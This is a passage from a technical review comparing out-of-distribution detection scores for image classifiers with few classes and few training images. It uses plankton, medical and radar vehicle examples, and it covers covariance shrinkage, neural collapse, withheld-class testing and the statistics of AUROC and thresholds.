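The medical tasks have at most seven classes. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 54 categories of plankton from a bay in southern China. Their near-OOD set contains 26 other categories, mostly plankton, from the same data set, so differences in equipment are much less useful for detecting OOD images than in the medical tests. One far-OOD set contains bubbles, particles and body fragments from the same waters, and the others are standard image benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

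ViM ranks first in their main near-OOD results, but those results show each score on whichever of nine networks gave it the best result. The supplement compares the scores on the same networks. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, averaged over three training runs.

| Score | Near-OOD, ResNet-18 | Near-OOD, ResNet-50 | Bubbles and particles, ResNet-18 | Bubbles and particles, ResNet-50 | Benchmark images, ResNet-18 | Benchmark images, ResNet-50 |
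|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Energy | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| k-NN | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ViM | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ReAct | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| ASH | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.29 |

Energy does 8 points better than the Mahalanobis distance on near-OOD plankton but 25 to 40 points worse on the benchmark images. k-NN is close to the best on near-OOD images and does well on the other two groups. The performance of ReAct and ASH depends heavily on the network, even though both networks classify about 95% of the known plankton correctly. Tuning set ReAct's threshold at the 99th percentile, so even clipping only the largest 1% of activations can hurt detection.

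Studies of insect images cover more classes but are less informative about small data sets. Saadati, Balu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution detection algorithms for robust insect classification*, applied MSP, Mahalanobis distance and energy to classifiers of 142 insect classes. Their data set has 2 million images, or about 14,000 per class, so even a score that clearly did best there might not be the best choice with a few hundred. *Deep learning powered real-time identification of insects using citizen science data* (2023) describes a classifier with 2,526 classes that uses only energy to detect OOD images. The best threshold separated ID from OOD images with 90% accuracy, which shows that energy can be useful with thousands of classes but not that it beats other scores.

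### How much applies to radar targets

An unknown vehicle in MSTAR is a new type of object recorded by the same radar. The most similar test is the one on near-OOD plankton, followed by the one on new surgical instruments. In both tests, energy did better than the last-layer Mahalanobis distance, and k-NN was about as good as energy or better. The Mahalanobis distance's large lead over energy in the medical averages therefore shouldn't be expected for a new vehicle type. That lead is more relevant to a change of radar or image processing, although nobody has tested this with the same set of scores on SAR images.

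The results for ViM conflict more directly, since it was far behind k-NN and Mahalanobis in Lee and Kim's main MSTAR experiment but is among the best scores on medical and plankton images. A shortage of training images can't fully explain the difference, because ViM did poorly on MSTAR even with 1,784 images, about twice as many as the MRI classifier had. The network and the size of the principal subspace may matter more.

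Classifier accuracy could also explain part of the disagreement between the medical and plankton results. The medical classifiers make many more mistakes than the plankton classifiers, and Krumpl and colleagues found that MSP often can't separate misclassified ID images from OOD ones. Han and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to detect near-OOD plankton better, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Inkawhich's ten-vehicle radar classifier was closer in accuracy to the plankton classifiers than to the medical ones. But radar classifiers become less accurate at new viewing angles, where logit-based scores could start to fail as they did on the medical images.

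## Why few classes and few training images change the ranking

Sensor classifiers often have few classes and few training images, and each shortage can change which score works best. With few images, any estimates a score takes from the training set become inaccurate. With few classes, training does little to make the network keep features that would reveal an unfamiliar object. Each explanation below is labeled derived if it follows mathematically from how the scores work, measured if experiments support it, or conjectured if it is plausible but untested.

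### What each score estimates from the training set

Every score performs worse if the network learns less from fewer images. Some scores also need estimates from the training images. The table lists these estimates for a network with 512 features and 90 training images in five classes, the size of Lee and Kim's smallest radar training set.

| Score | Needed besides the network |
|---|---|
| MSP, maximum logit, energy | nothing |
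| ASH, SCALE | a percentile setting, but no training images |
| ReAct | one clipping level |
| k-NN | 90 stored feature vectors |
| ViM | a principal subspace and one scaling factor |
| Mahalanobis | 5 class means and 131,328 covariance entries |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, plus a second mean and covariance matrix |

### Why 90 images cannot fill a covariance matrix

The shared covariance matrix S is computed from the deviations of the training features from their class means. Within a class these deviations add up to zero, so n images give at most n − 1 independent directions. For any network, N images in C classes therefore give S a rank of at most N − C, which is 90 − 5 = 85 here. With 512 features, at least 427 directions have zero variance, so S cannot be inverted.

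A matrix that can be inverted may still be inaccurate. If the m features are Gaussian, the average squared distance of a *new* ID image from its class mean is about

N · m / (N − C − m − 1)

With 512 features and five classes, the average squared Mahalanobis distance for new images of known vehicles is about 720 with 1,784 training images and 3,750 with 600. The average for the training images is always 512, so a threshold set on them would reject many new images of known vehicles. This probably contributed to the rejection of almost every known vehicle in Lee and Kim's smallest experiments. The distances of unknown vehicles also grow as the training set shrinks, so AUROC can fall much less than the threshold results suggest.

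### Three ways to repair the matrix

The pseudo-inverse makes the calculation possible by leaving out the directions in which the training features have zero variance. The score therefore ignores even large deviations in those directions.

Dimension reduction also removes directions with small but nonzero variance. *ReMaD* (2026) keeps the directions with the most variance, up to 95% of the total variance, on the grounds that the others mostly magnify noise. This suits near-OOD images like those of Ren and colleagues better than far-OOD images like Kamoi and Kobayashi's house numbers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested a similar projection on near- and far-OOD sets. The projection improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on VGG-13, an older convolutional network, but in only 9 of 32 on fine-tuned ViTs.

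Shrinkage keeps every direction and mixes S with a matrix that has the same variance in all of them:

S_α = (1 − α) · S + α · (tr(S)/m) · I

tr(S)/m is the average variance per feature, I is the identity matrix, and α lies between 0 and 1. Shrinkage raises the small variances and lowers the large ones without changing their total.

Suppose a class has two training images, with features (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The mean is (0, 0), and S has 4 and 0 on the diagonal. The average variance is 2, so with α = 0.1 the new diagonal entries are 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The table gives the squared distances of two test images.

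| Method | Test image (3, 0) | Test image (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | 2.25 | 0 |
| Adding 0.00001 to the diagonal | 2.25 | 100,000 |
| Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | 2.37 | 5 |
| Shrinkage, α = 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The second image scores as perfectly familiar with the pseudo-inverse and extremely unfamiliar with the tiny constant. Two training images don't justify either result. At α = 1, the score is the Euclidean distance on a different scale.

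Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage computes α from the training features alone. It divides the estimated sampling error of S by the squared difference between S and the equal-variance matrix, and caps the result at 1. Having fewer images increases the error and therefore α. For the shared covariance, each feature vector needs its class mean subtracted before it is passed to a library function, because these functions usually subtract only the overall mean.

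Shrinkage can't fix cases where the OOD signal lies in high-variance directions, because the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight by design, even when the covariance is exactly right. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), whose detector uses Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, points to such cases.

### What shrinkage does for the ranking

The clearest experiment on sample size is in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023), which fine-tuned a language model to sort user requests into 12 classes, with five examples of each. Increasing only the number of examples used to estimate the covariance, from the 60 training examples to about 30,000, raised AUROC from 0.85 to 0.99. The network fine-tuned on 60 examples therefore already separated familiar from unfamiliar requests, and the lower AUROC came from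 the poor covariance estimate.

Most of the gain came with the first 400 examples. That is fewer than the model's 768 features, so the matrix still had no inverse. A better estimate of the main directions apparently mattered more than being able to invert it.

In practice the extra examples don't exist, so Talur and colleagues tried shrinkage with α = 0.1. The table gives AUROC for five training examples per class, averaged over 20 runs.

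| Data set | Classes | Training examples | Mahalanobis, pseudo-inverse | Mahalanobis, shrinkage | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, grouped | 3 | 15 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| SNIPS | 5 | 25 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| ROSTD | 12 | 60 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 750 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Shrinkage moves the Mahalanobis distance from clearly last to about level with energy. Ledoit-Wolf and keeping only the diagonal of S gave almost the same results as the fixed α. A ranking of scores on a small data set may therefore depend more on how the covariance is inverted than on the scores themselves. However, the language model had been pre-trained on 160 gigabytes of text, and a radar network trained from scratch on five images per class would have much poorer features.

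Image experiments show a similar reversal, but its cause is less certain. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared scores on 16 pairs of ID and OOD image sets, first with all the training images and then with 10% of them. Without OOD data for tuning, the Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs with the full training sets but on only 3 with the reduced ones. Its wins over MSP fell from 14 to 7.

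Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance estimate, but poorer features seem at least as likely a cause, because the network also learned from only a tenth of CIFAR-10. That tenth is still 5,000 images, and a ResNet-34 like theirs has 512 features, so the covariance matrix has an inverse. By the formula above, the average distance would be only about 12% larger for new images than for training images.

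The paper's alternative, the average squared distance to the training images of a class, needs no covariance. It beat the Mahalanobis distance on 4 pairs with the full sets and on 10 with the reduced ones. Weighting directions by their variance was therefore less useful with the reduced sets, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the weights were inaccurate or the directions had become less informative.

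### Gaps between stored images

The k-NN distance doesn't require estimating a matrix, but it does need training images close to every new ID image. The density formula behind the score implies that cutting the training set to a twentieth of its size multiplies the distance to the k-th neighbor by 20^(1/D), where D is the number of dimensions along which the features actually vary. This factor is 4.5 for two dimensions, 1.35 for ten and 1.03 for a hundred.

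With fewer training images, the distance to the nearest one grows more for images of known objects than for images of unknown ones. This can change the ranking, whereas multiplying every distance by the same factor would not. Suppose a vehicle's training images lie at intervals of 1 along a straight line in feature space, and the images of an unknown vehicle lie along a parallel line 3 units away. With k = 1, a new image of the known vehicle scores at most 0.5, and an image of the unknown vehicle scores at least 3. If only every tenth training image remains, the known vehicle scores up to 5 and the unknown one between 3 and 5.8. AUROC falls from 1 to 0.80, even with the same features.

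This effect can be derived, but it is uncertain how much of k-NN's losses on radar images it explains. Lee and Kim retrained the network on each smaller set, so their results reflect both wider gaps between stored vectors and poorer features. Training a radar network on the full set and then storing fewer of its vectors, as Sun and colleagues did for ImageNet, would isolate the effect of the gaps.

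The error bound of Ghosal and colleagues allows a smaller training set to have a large effect only if the features actually occupy few dimensions, so the bound alone doesn't show whether the effect is large. With k = 5 and 512 features, its first term rises only from 0.989 to 0.994 when the training set shrinks from 1,784 images to 90. With ten features, it rises from 0.56 to 0.75.

### Clipping levels and overfitting

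Having few training images can make ReAct's threshold imprecise, even though ReAct estimates only this one number from a long list of feature values. For 90 images with 512 features, the list has 46,080 values, but the features of one image tend to rise and fall together, so the values are not independent. If they were, a threshold set at the 90th percentile would have a true percentile of 90, give or take 0.14 points. In the worst case, where all the features of an image exceed the threshold together or not at all, the uncertainty is √(0.9 × 0.1/90), or 3.2 points. It grows to 9.5 points if near-duplicates leave only ten distinct views.

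An error of that size could matter because ReAct was sensitive to the percentile on ImageNet. The range of possible errors is derived, but the claim that instability harms ReAct on small sensor sets is a conjecture. A badly chosen percentile is probably the greater risk.

Energy needs no further estimates, but the classifier's overfitting still affects it. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by making the logits larger. Doubling the logits 4, 1 and 0 lowers the loss from 0.066 to 0.003 and the energy from −4.07 to −8.00. Doubling the logits of every image would hardly change how the images rank by energy, but detection suffers when the logits grow mainly for memorized images, because new images of known vehicles then have energies closer to those of unknown vehicles.

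In Inkawhich's results, the AUROC of a logit-based score rose with the number of training images per vehicle, which fits this account. But more images also improve the features, so the results don't isolate the effect of overfitting. Energy and distance-based scores use the same features, so energy avoids the second source of error but not the first.

### How a classifier can lose what makes an object unfamiliar

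Suppose three known vehicles differ in length, and the network learns to measure only that. If an unknown vehicle is as long as one of the three, its features match that vehicle's class mean, even if it has a turret that the known vehicles lack. More training images of the three known vehicles wouldn't help, because looking for a turret doesn't help tell them apart.

The means of C classes differ along at most C − 1 directions, so the means of five vehicle classes differ along at most four. If training removes all other variation from the last-layer features, every score computed from them can depend only on those four directions. The effect on each score depends on where the unknown image falls in feature space. The table assumes that the training features cluster tightly around their class means.

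| Position of the unknown image's features | MSP | Energy | k-NN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on a known class mean | familiar | familiar | familiar | familiar |
| halfway between two class means | unfamiliar | usually unfamiliar | unfamiliar | unfamiliar |
| twice as far from the origin as a class mean, in the same direction | familiar | familiar | familiar | unfamiliar |
| slightly outside the C − 1 directions | familiar | familiar | familiar | unfamiliar if training features vary even less there |

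These entries are derived. k-NN scores the third image as familiar because it scales features to unit length, and Mahalanobis++ would do the same. ReAct, ViM and the combined scores can't help in the first row either. Lee and Kim's rankings could have changed so much with the choice of unknown vehicles because different vehicles fall in different rows, but this is conjecture.

Unfamiliar inputs can be closer to a class mean than ordinary ones. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a filter removed waves below 4 Hz from recordings of brain activity. The Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.32 and 0.25 on two data sets, so the filtered recordings were usually scored as more familiar than the originals.

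### How much variation networks discard

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured how many directions networks really use. They trained ResNet-50s on eight specialized image sets, including tissue samples, satellite images and rocks. Their measure, effective rank, is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i. Two directions with equal shares give 2, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give only 1.2.

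On six of the eight sets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, although the network had 2,048 features. It was about 62 times the number of classes for rocks and 13 times for garbage. The images within those classes vary widely, and Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that a network can't remove so much variation without also losing what it needs for classification. Training on few classes therefore doesn't always leave the features with few directions. Vehicles look different in radar images taken from different sides, which may preserve some variation, but the study included no radar images.

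A weak signal usually remains. On the six severely affected sets, OOD images still had larger components outside the main directions than ID images in 28 of 30 runs. The Mahalanobis distance can magnify such small differences, but shrinkage limits how much, because it raises the variance assigned to those directions. A radar classifier with few classes and few images faces both problems, and the shrinkage used to compensate for having few images makes the weak signal harder to detect.

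Yang, Kar and colleagues also tried to restore the discarded features by training the network to imitate the parts of DINOv2's features that don't separate the classes. The far-OOD FPR95 of Mahalanobis, ViM and k-NN fell by 11 to 13 points, and the effective rank rose in 39 of 40 runs. This supports the explanation, but DINOv2 was also trained on other kinds of images, which could improve detection by itself.

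General-purpose features help mostly with images from a different domain. DINOv2's own features had an FPR95 of 1% on those images but 81% on held-out classes from the same domain. Such features may help a radar classifier reject a photograph without helping it detect a new type of vehicle.

### Neural collapse

The extreme form of this loss is neural collapse, which researchers observe late in the training of accurate classifiers. It has four parts:

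- The features of each class shrink toward their class mean.
- The class means, measured from their overall average, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
- The weight vector of each class points in the same direction as its class mean.
- The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

With C classes, the cosine between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1), so the angle between them approaches 120° for three classes, 104° for five, 96° for ten and just over 90° for a thousand. With fewer classes, the means are farther apart but span fewer dimensions.

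Studies disagree on whether collapse helps or harms detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* found that adding a training penalty that pulls features toward their class means made detection worse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment by Harun and colleagues in which stronger collapse helped. Both results are possible, since tight clusters make it easier to detect images whose features fall between clusters and harder to detect those whose features fall within one.

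### Choosing a score from the geometry of the features

In the revised version of their 2025 study, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier asked whether the degree of collapse predicts which scores work well. They trained VGG-13 networks from scratch in three ways and fine-tuned ViTs on four ID sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its labels merged into 20 groups, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They compared 22 scores on near, mid and far OOD sets, and measured collapse with eight numbers computed from the training data and the last layer's weights.

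Among pairs of networks trained with the same method, those with more similar collapse measurements tended to rank the scores more similarly, with correlations of 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 for the three VGG-13 methods and 0.70 for the ViTs. The correlations stayed significant after accounting for performance on ID data, but one of the four vanished when the comparison was limited to variation within the same ID set. These correlations don't show that collapse causes the rankings.

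Next, they trained a simple model on the VGG-13 results to shortlist scores based on the eight measurements, and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. They judged it by regret, the difference in AUGRC between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22. AUGRC is the share of all images that are accepted mistakes, averaged over all thresholds and multiplied by 1,000. CTM, the best single choice, scores an image by the largest cosine between its features and a class's weights.

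| OOD type | Always CTM | Shortlist from geometry | Random shortlist of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 0.93 | 1.46 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Far | 2.57 | 0.50 | 1.43 |

The shortlist cuts regret by 55% to 80% compared with CTM. But it contains about eight scores, and its regret is calculated using only the best of them, which a user without OOD images couldn't identify. A random shortlist of the same size is a fairer baseline for estimating what the geometry contributes. The cut relative to that baseline is 36% for near-OOD and mid-OOD images and 65% for far-OOD images.

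The method doesn't transfer well to other kinds of networks. On the fine-tuned ViTs, the geometry shortlist had an average regret of 3.01, compared with 2.08 for a random shortlist. With classifiers built on frozen DINOv2 and CLIP encoders, its average regret on far-OOD images was 8.08, compared with 0.85 for always using Mahalanobis++. On ImageNet networks, it did about as well as a random shortlist.

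All the images were natural photographs, and no ID set had fewer than ten classes or 500 training images per class, so applying the shortlist to a five-class radar classifier would be a guess. The measurements need no OOD data, so they could still show whether such a classifier has collapsed.

The same study tested ReAct and ASH-S on nine logit-based scores. ReAct, clipping at the 90th percentile, made the average AUGRC worse for all nine scores on both VGG-13 and ResNet-18. With the energy score on ResNet-18, it helped in only 21% of comparisons. ASH-S changed the averages very little. ReAct did by far the most harm on TinyImageNet, which has the most classes, so these results don't suggest that ReAct fails because there are few classes.

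### Changing the number of classes alone

Few experiments separate the effect of class count from that of sample size. *MOS* (2021) comes closest for images, by raising the number of ImageNet classes from 50 to 1,000 in two ways. With a fixed number of images per class, the FPR95 of MSP on iNaturalist rose by 42 points. With the total fixed at 35,000 images, so that each class shrank from 700 images to 35, it rose by 57 points. Most of the larger increase therefore came from adding classes, and the rest from having fewer images per class.

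A model in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* suggests why more classes can hurt a score like energy. It places Gaussian classes at the same distance δ from a group of OOD images and √2 · δ from one another. The gap between the average scores of the two groups is then proportional to

(1 − q)(1 + q − Cq), with q = exp(−δ²/4)

For δ = 4, this is 0.95 with three classes, 0.82 with ten and 0.10 with fifty. An OOD image gets a little evidence from every class, and with many classes the total is comparable to the strong evidence that an ID image gets from one. This result is derived from a model that holds the class positions fixed, so it doesn't account for the features that training discards. Having few classes can make detection easier by reducing crowding or harder by removing information, and the larger effect will differ between data sets.

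The two versions of CIFAR-100, one with 20 merged classes and one with the original 100, use the same images. On VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit were among the best scores with 20 classes, while scores based on feature angles or decision boundaries did better with 100. On ResNet-18, however, CTM was the best single choice for both versions on near-OOD and far-OOD images. Each merged class also contains several kinds of object, unlike a class in a radar dataset with few vehicle types.

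The only direct comparison here for very few classes comes from *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), which trained classifiers to recognize either two or three classes of imagined movement from brain signals. Energy worked significantly better with two classes on one data set and with three on another. On the last data set, no score differed significantly between two and three classes.

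## Comparing scores and setting a threshold with little data

Published rankings disagree too much to show which score will work on a new sensor classifier, so the scores have to be tested on that classifier's own images. Often all of these images show known classes, which leaves no examples of unknown classes to test on. A withheld-class test creates them by leaving a class out of training and checking which scores flag its images.

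### The withheld-class test

1. Fix the classifier, including its starting weights, augmentation and stopping rule. The best score can change with the training recipe, so any later change means repeating the test.
2. List the inputs that the detector should flag and those it should accept. For a radar vehicle classifier, the first list might include new vehicle types, pictures from other sensors, and known vehicles seen from a very different angle.
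3. Choose the candidates: MSP, energy, k-NN distance, Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage, and one activation-shaping method such as ReAct. One score of each kind is enough, because every extra candidate is another chance for a lucky winner.
4. Remove one class from the training set, retrain the network, and refit everything that the scores estimate from training images.
5. Score test images of the remaining classes and of the removed class, and compute AUROC and FPR95 for each score.
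6. Put the class back and repeat with the next one, until every class has had its turn.
7. Report every split, along with the average and the worst result.

Step 4 can't be skipped, because a network trained on a vehicle has learned features that distinguish that vehicle. For the same reason, a pretrained encoder should not have seen the withheld class.

Withholding one vehicle at a time requires training ten networks for ten vehicles, and these networks come closest to the final classifier, which is trained on all ten. It also keeps hard cases in the evaluation. The BTR60 and BTR70 are similar armored personnel carriers, so the BTR60 is harder to flag when the BTR70 stays in the training set than when both are withheld.

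The worst split matters because results vary so much between classes. Shaya divided 40 vehicle types into four groups and left each group in turn without training images at the test angle. With a 30° gap to the nearest training angle, accuracy on those types ranged from 18.5% to 40.5%, and most of that spread depended on which group was left out. The Mahalanobis distance's performance also varied widely across Lee and Kim's radar splits, so reporting a single split could have made it look excellent or useless.

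Withheld classes represent only new types of object. Photographs, noise and blank frames need a separate test, which takes little compute because it requires no retraining.

### Keeping near-identical views together

Suppose the radar records a vehicle once per degree around a full circle, and a random 20% of the images go into the test set. Each test image has a neighbor one degree away on either side, and for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of test images, neither neighbor is in the training set. The other 96% have a near-copy in training. These near-copies make known vehicles look more familiar than they will in use, which raises AUROC and lowers the threshold.

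It is better to split by physical vehicle or by recording. If there is only one recording, whole sectors of the circle can go into one set or the other, with a few degrees discarded at each boundary. This errs in the opposite direction, because the test images show sides of the vehicle that are absent from the network's training data.

MSTAR's standard split uses two separate recordings, but even these are not fully independent. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that both sets show the same vehicles in the same places, at almost the same azimuth angles. The sets therefore share background clutter, which *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that networks overfit.

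This can inflate results on the withheld-class test too. Removing a vehicle from training also removes the patch of ground it appears on, so a score may flag the withheld vehicle because the ground is unfamiliar. Blanking out the vehicle in every image, retraining, and repeating the test can check for this. If AUROC stays high, the score can detect the withheld class from the background alone.

### Tuning without the test classes

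The withheld class must not be used to tune the scores that are tested on it. Zhang and colleagues criticize several earlier papers for tuning on test images.

With a small data set, we can avoid this by withholding two classes at a time. To choose k for a test on vehicle A, we train a network without A and B and find the k that best separates B from the known vehicles. We repeat this with every other vehicle as B and take the k with the best average separation. Then we train a network that leaves out only A and test that k on A. With ten vehicles, this takes 45 networks for the pairs, since each is used for both of its missing vehicles, and ten more for the final tests.

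If 55 training runs are too many, the settings can be fixed in advance. For example, k can be 5 if every class has many more distinct views than that, and Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage can be used because it needs no OOD images. Results at neighboring values of k are also worth reporting, because a score that is best at only one value will probably not keep its lead.

The known images also need to be divided, as in Novello and colleagues' work on merging scores. Even when data is scarce, images used to choose a score should not be reused in the final test, because they make the score look better than it is.

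### How precise an AUROC is

The Hanley-McNeil formula estimates the sampling error of an AUROC. *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* uses it for medical studies that report no error of their own. For an AUROC of A, measured on n₁ OOD images and n₀ ID images, the variance is

[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ approximates the chance that two random OOD images both score higher than the same ID image, and Q₂ the chance that one OOD image scores higher than two ID images.

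For A = 0.90 and 50 images of each kind, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. The variance is

(0.09 + 49 × 0.0082 + 49 × 0.0426) / 2,500 = 0.00103

and its square root, the standard error, is 0.032. A 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.84 to 0.96. The formula uses only the AUROC and the group sizes, but it seems accurate enough for planning. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it on 40 data sets with a method that uses the individual scores, and the two disagreed most where there were only eight or 16 positive cases.

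If the AUROCs of two scores each have a standard error of 0.032 and are measured on separate sets of images, their difference has a standard error of √2 × 0.032 = 0.045. One score then has to lead by about 0.09, or two standard errors, before chance is an unlikely explanation. Testing both scores on the same images reduces the lead needed, because an unusually difficult set lowers both AUROCs. If the errors of the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8, a lead of 0.04 is enough.

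*Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases of each kind are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in AUROC between two tests. It assumes that the weaker test has an AUROC of 0.80 and that both tests are run on the same cases.

| Real difference in AUROC | Weakly correlated scores (0.3) | Strongly correlated scores (0.8) |
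|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2,807 | 909 |
| 0.04 | 693 | 225 |
| 0.06 | 304 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 107 | 36 |

A radar test with 200 images per group can therefore detect a 10-point gap, but not the 1- or 2-point gaps that often separate scores on benchmarks.

### Resampling vehicles instead of images

Paired resampling directly estimates the uncertainty in the difference between two AUROCs. The software package *pROC* randomly resamples the test images with replacement, so some images can appear more than once and others not at all. It computes both AUROCs on the same resampled set and takes their difference. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the standard deviation of the differences is the standard error.

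Both this procedure and the Hanley-McNeil formula assume that the images are independent. If each group of 50 images is ten sets of five near-identical views, it holds only about ten independent images, and the standard error is 0.074 instead of 0.032. Medical studies have the same problem when one patient supplies several images. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* kept both photographs from each patient together when drawing from a test set with two eye photographs per patient, because drawing single images would have understated the variance. For radar, the unit to draw is the physical vehicle, or a block of neighboring views if there is only one vehicle of each type.

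Blocks of views show how precisely the test measured one withheld vehicle, but not how well a score will do on the next unknown type. Estimating that requires treating each whole split as one unit. In Lee and Kim's five splits, k-NN's AUROC exceeded the Mahalanobis distance's by −0.03, 0.18, 0.12, 0.45 and 0.02. The average difference is 0.15, but its 95% interval by the usual *t* formula runs from −0.08 to 0.38, so these splits don't settle which score is better. The splits also share vehicles, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

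When the test can't distinguish two scores, it seems sensible to choose the one that performs better on its worst split or, if they tie there too, the one with fewer settings.

### Why the threshold needs held-out images

Once the score is chosen, the final network is trained on all the classes, and the threshold is set using images of known classes that were not used for training or tuning. Training images tend to score lower than new images of the same classes because both the network and the score were fitted to them, so a threshold set on training images would be too low. This is probably why the Mahalanobis distance rejected almost every known vehicle in Lee and Kim's smallest experiments.

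An obvious threshold is the score that 5% of the held-out ID images exceed. With few images, however, the share of *new* ID images above it can be quite different from 5%. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, use the Beta distribution to describe this variation and confirm it on 53 separate calibration sets of house numbers. If the threshold is the fifth-largest of 100 held-out scores, the detector flags 5% of new ID images on average, but under this distribution the rate ranges from about 2% to 9% for nine out of ten calibration sets.

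### Where 59 and 299 come from

A stricter rule uses the largest held-out score as the threshold. Let q be the score that exactly 5% of all ID inputs exceed. The detector flags more than 5% of them only if the threshold is below q, and this happens only if all n held-out scores are below q. Each is below q with probability 0.95, so for independent images the probability that all of them are is 0.95ⁿ. To be 95% confident of flagging at most 5%, we need

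0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

so 59 images are enough. For a limit of 1%, the condition is 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 298.1, or 299 images. Pérot, Le Cocguen and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization*, list the same two numbers. The rule, named after the statistician Samuel Wilks, makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

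Confidence drops quickly with fewer images. *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (National Academies, 2012) gives a confidence of only 54% for the 5% limit with 15 observations. Near-duplicates also lower confidence. If 59 images amount to ten independent views, it is about 40%.

The largest score is also a crude threshold because it depends on one extreme image. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) simulated 1,000 samples of 59 values and found that the maximum varied widely from sample to sample. With more images, a lower-ranked score can serve as the threshold. The table follows from the general formula in *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026). Every row gives 95% confidence that the threshold flags at most 5% of ID inputs.

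| Independent held-out images | Threshold | ID inputs flagged on average |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | largest score | 1.7% |
| 93 | second-largest | 2.1% |
| 181 | fifth-largest | 2.7% |
| 311 | tenth-largest | 3.2% |

These limits don't determine how many OOD inputs the detector will catch. Suppose ID scores follow a Gaussian with mean 0, OOD scores follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. A threshold that flags exactly 5% of ID inputs catches 64% of OOD inputs. A threshold set at the typical largest score among 59 ID images catches 45%, and one set at the typical largest score among 299 catches 24%. A stricter limit on false alarms means missing more OOD inputs, so an operator who fears a missed vehicle more than a false alarm may prefer a lower threshold that doesn't guarantee such a limit.

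The limits also hold only while new ID inputs come from the same conditions as the held-out ones. Rainey and colleagues set a k-NN threshold on simulated radar images, and it flagged far too many real ones. A larger k hardly helped. For one network, raising k from 1 to 100 lowered the share flagged only from 30% to 25%. You can't detect this problem in advance with held-out images from the training sites. In one of Shaya's experiments, a network was 96.8% accurate on held-out images from familiar scenes but 22.8% accurate on images from new scenes. The threshold needs to be reset with new held-out images whenever the site, the sensor or the network changes.

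### One threshold or one for each class

A single threshold can accept very different shares of images from different classes. Guarrera and colleagues set one to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images overall. With energy, the share accepted ranged from 91% to 98% depending on the predicted class, and with k-NN from 88% to 99%. For a network that recognizes 43 types of traffic sign, k-NN accepted only 33% of the images in one class. The overall acceptance rate therefore depends on the mix of classes. If most inputs belong to the class with 88% acceptance, the false alarm rate is nearly 12% instead of 5%.

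Guarrera and colleagues set a separate threshold for each predicted class, which brought the acceptance rate for every CIFAR-10 class to between 94.9% and 95.0%. Rates this close suggest that they measured acceptance on the same images they used to set the thresholds, so rates on new images would vary more. The separate thresholds usually missed only slightly more OOD images. With the energy score, the share missed rose from 38% to 41% on CIFAR-10, but from 58% to 66% on ImageNet.

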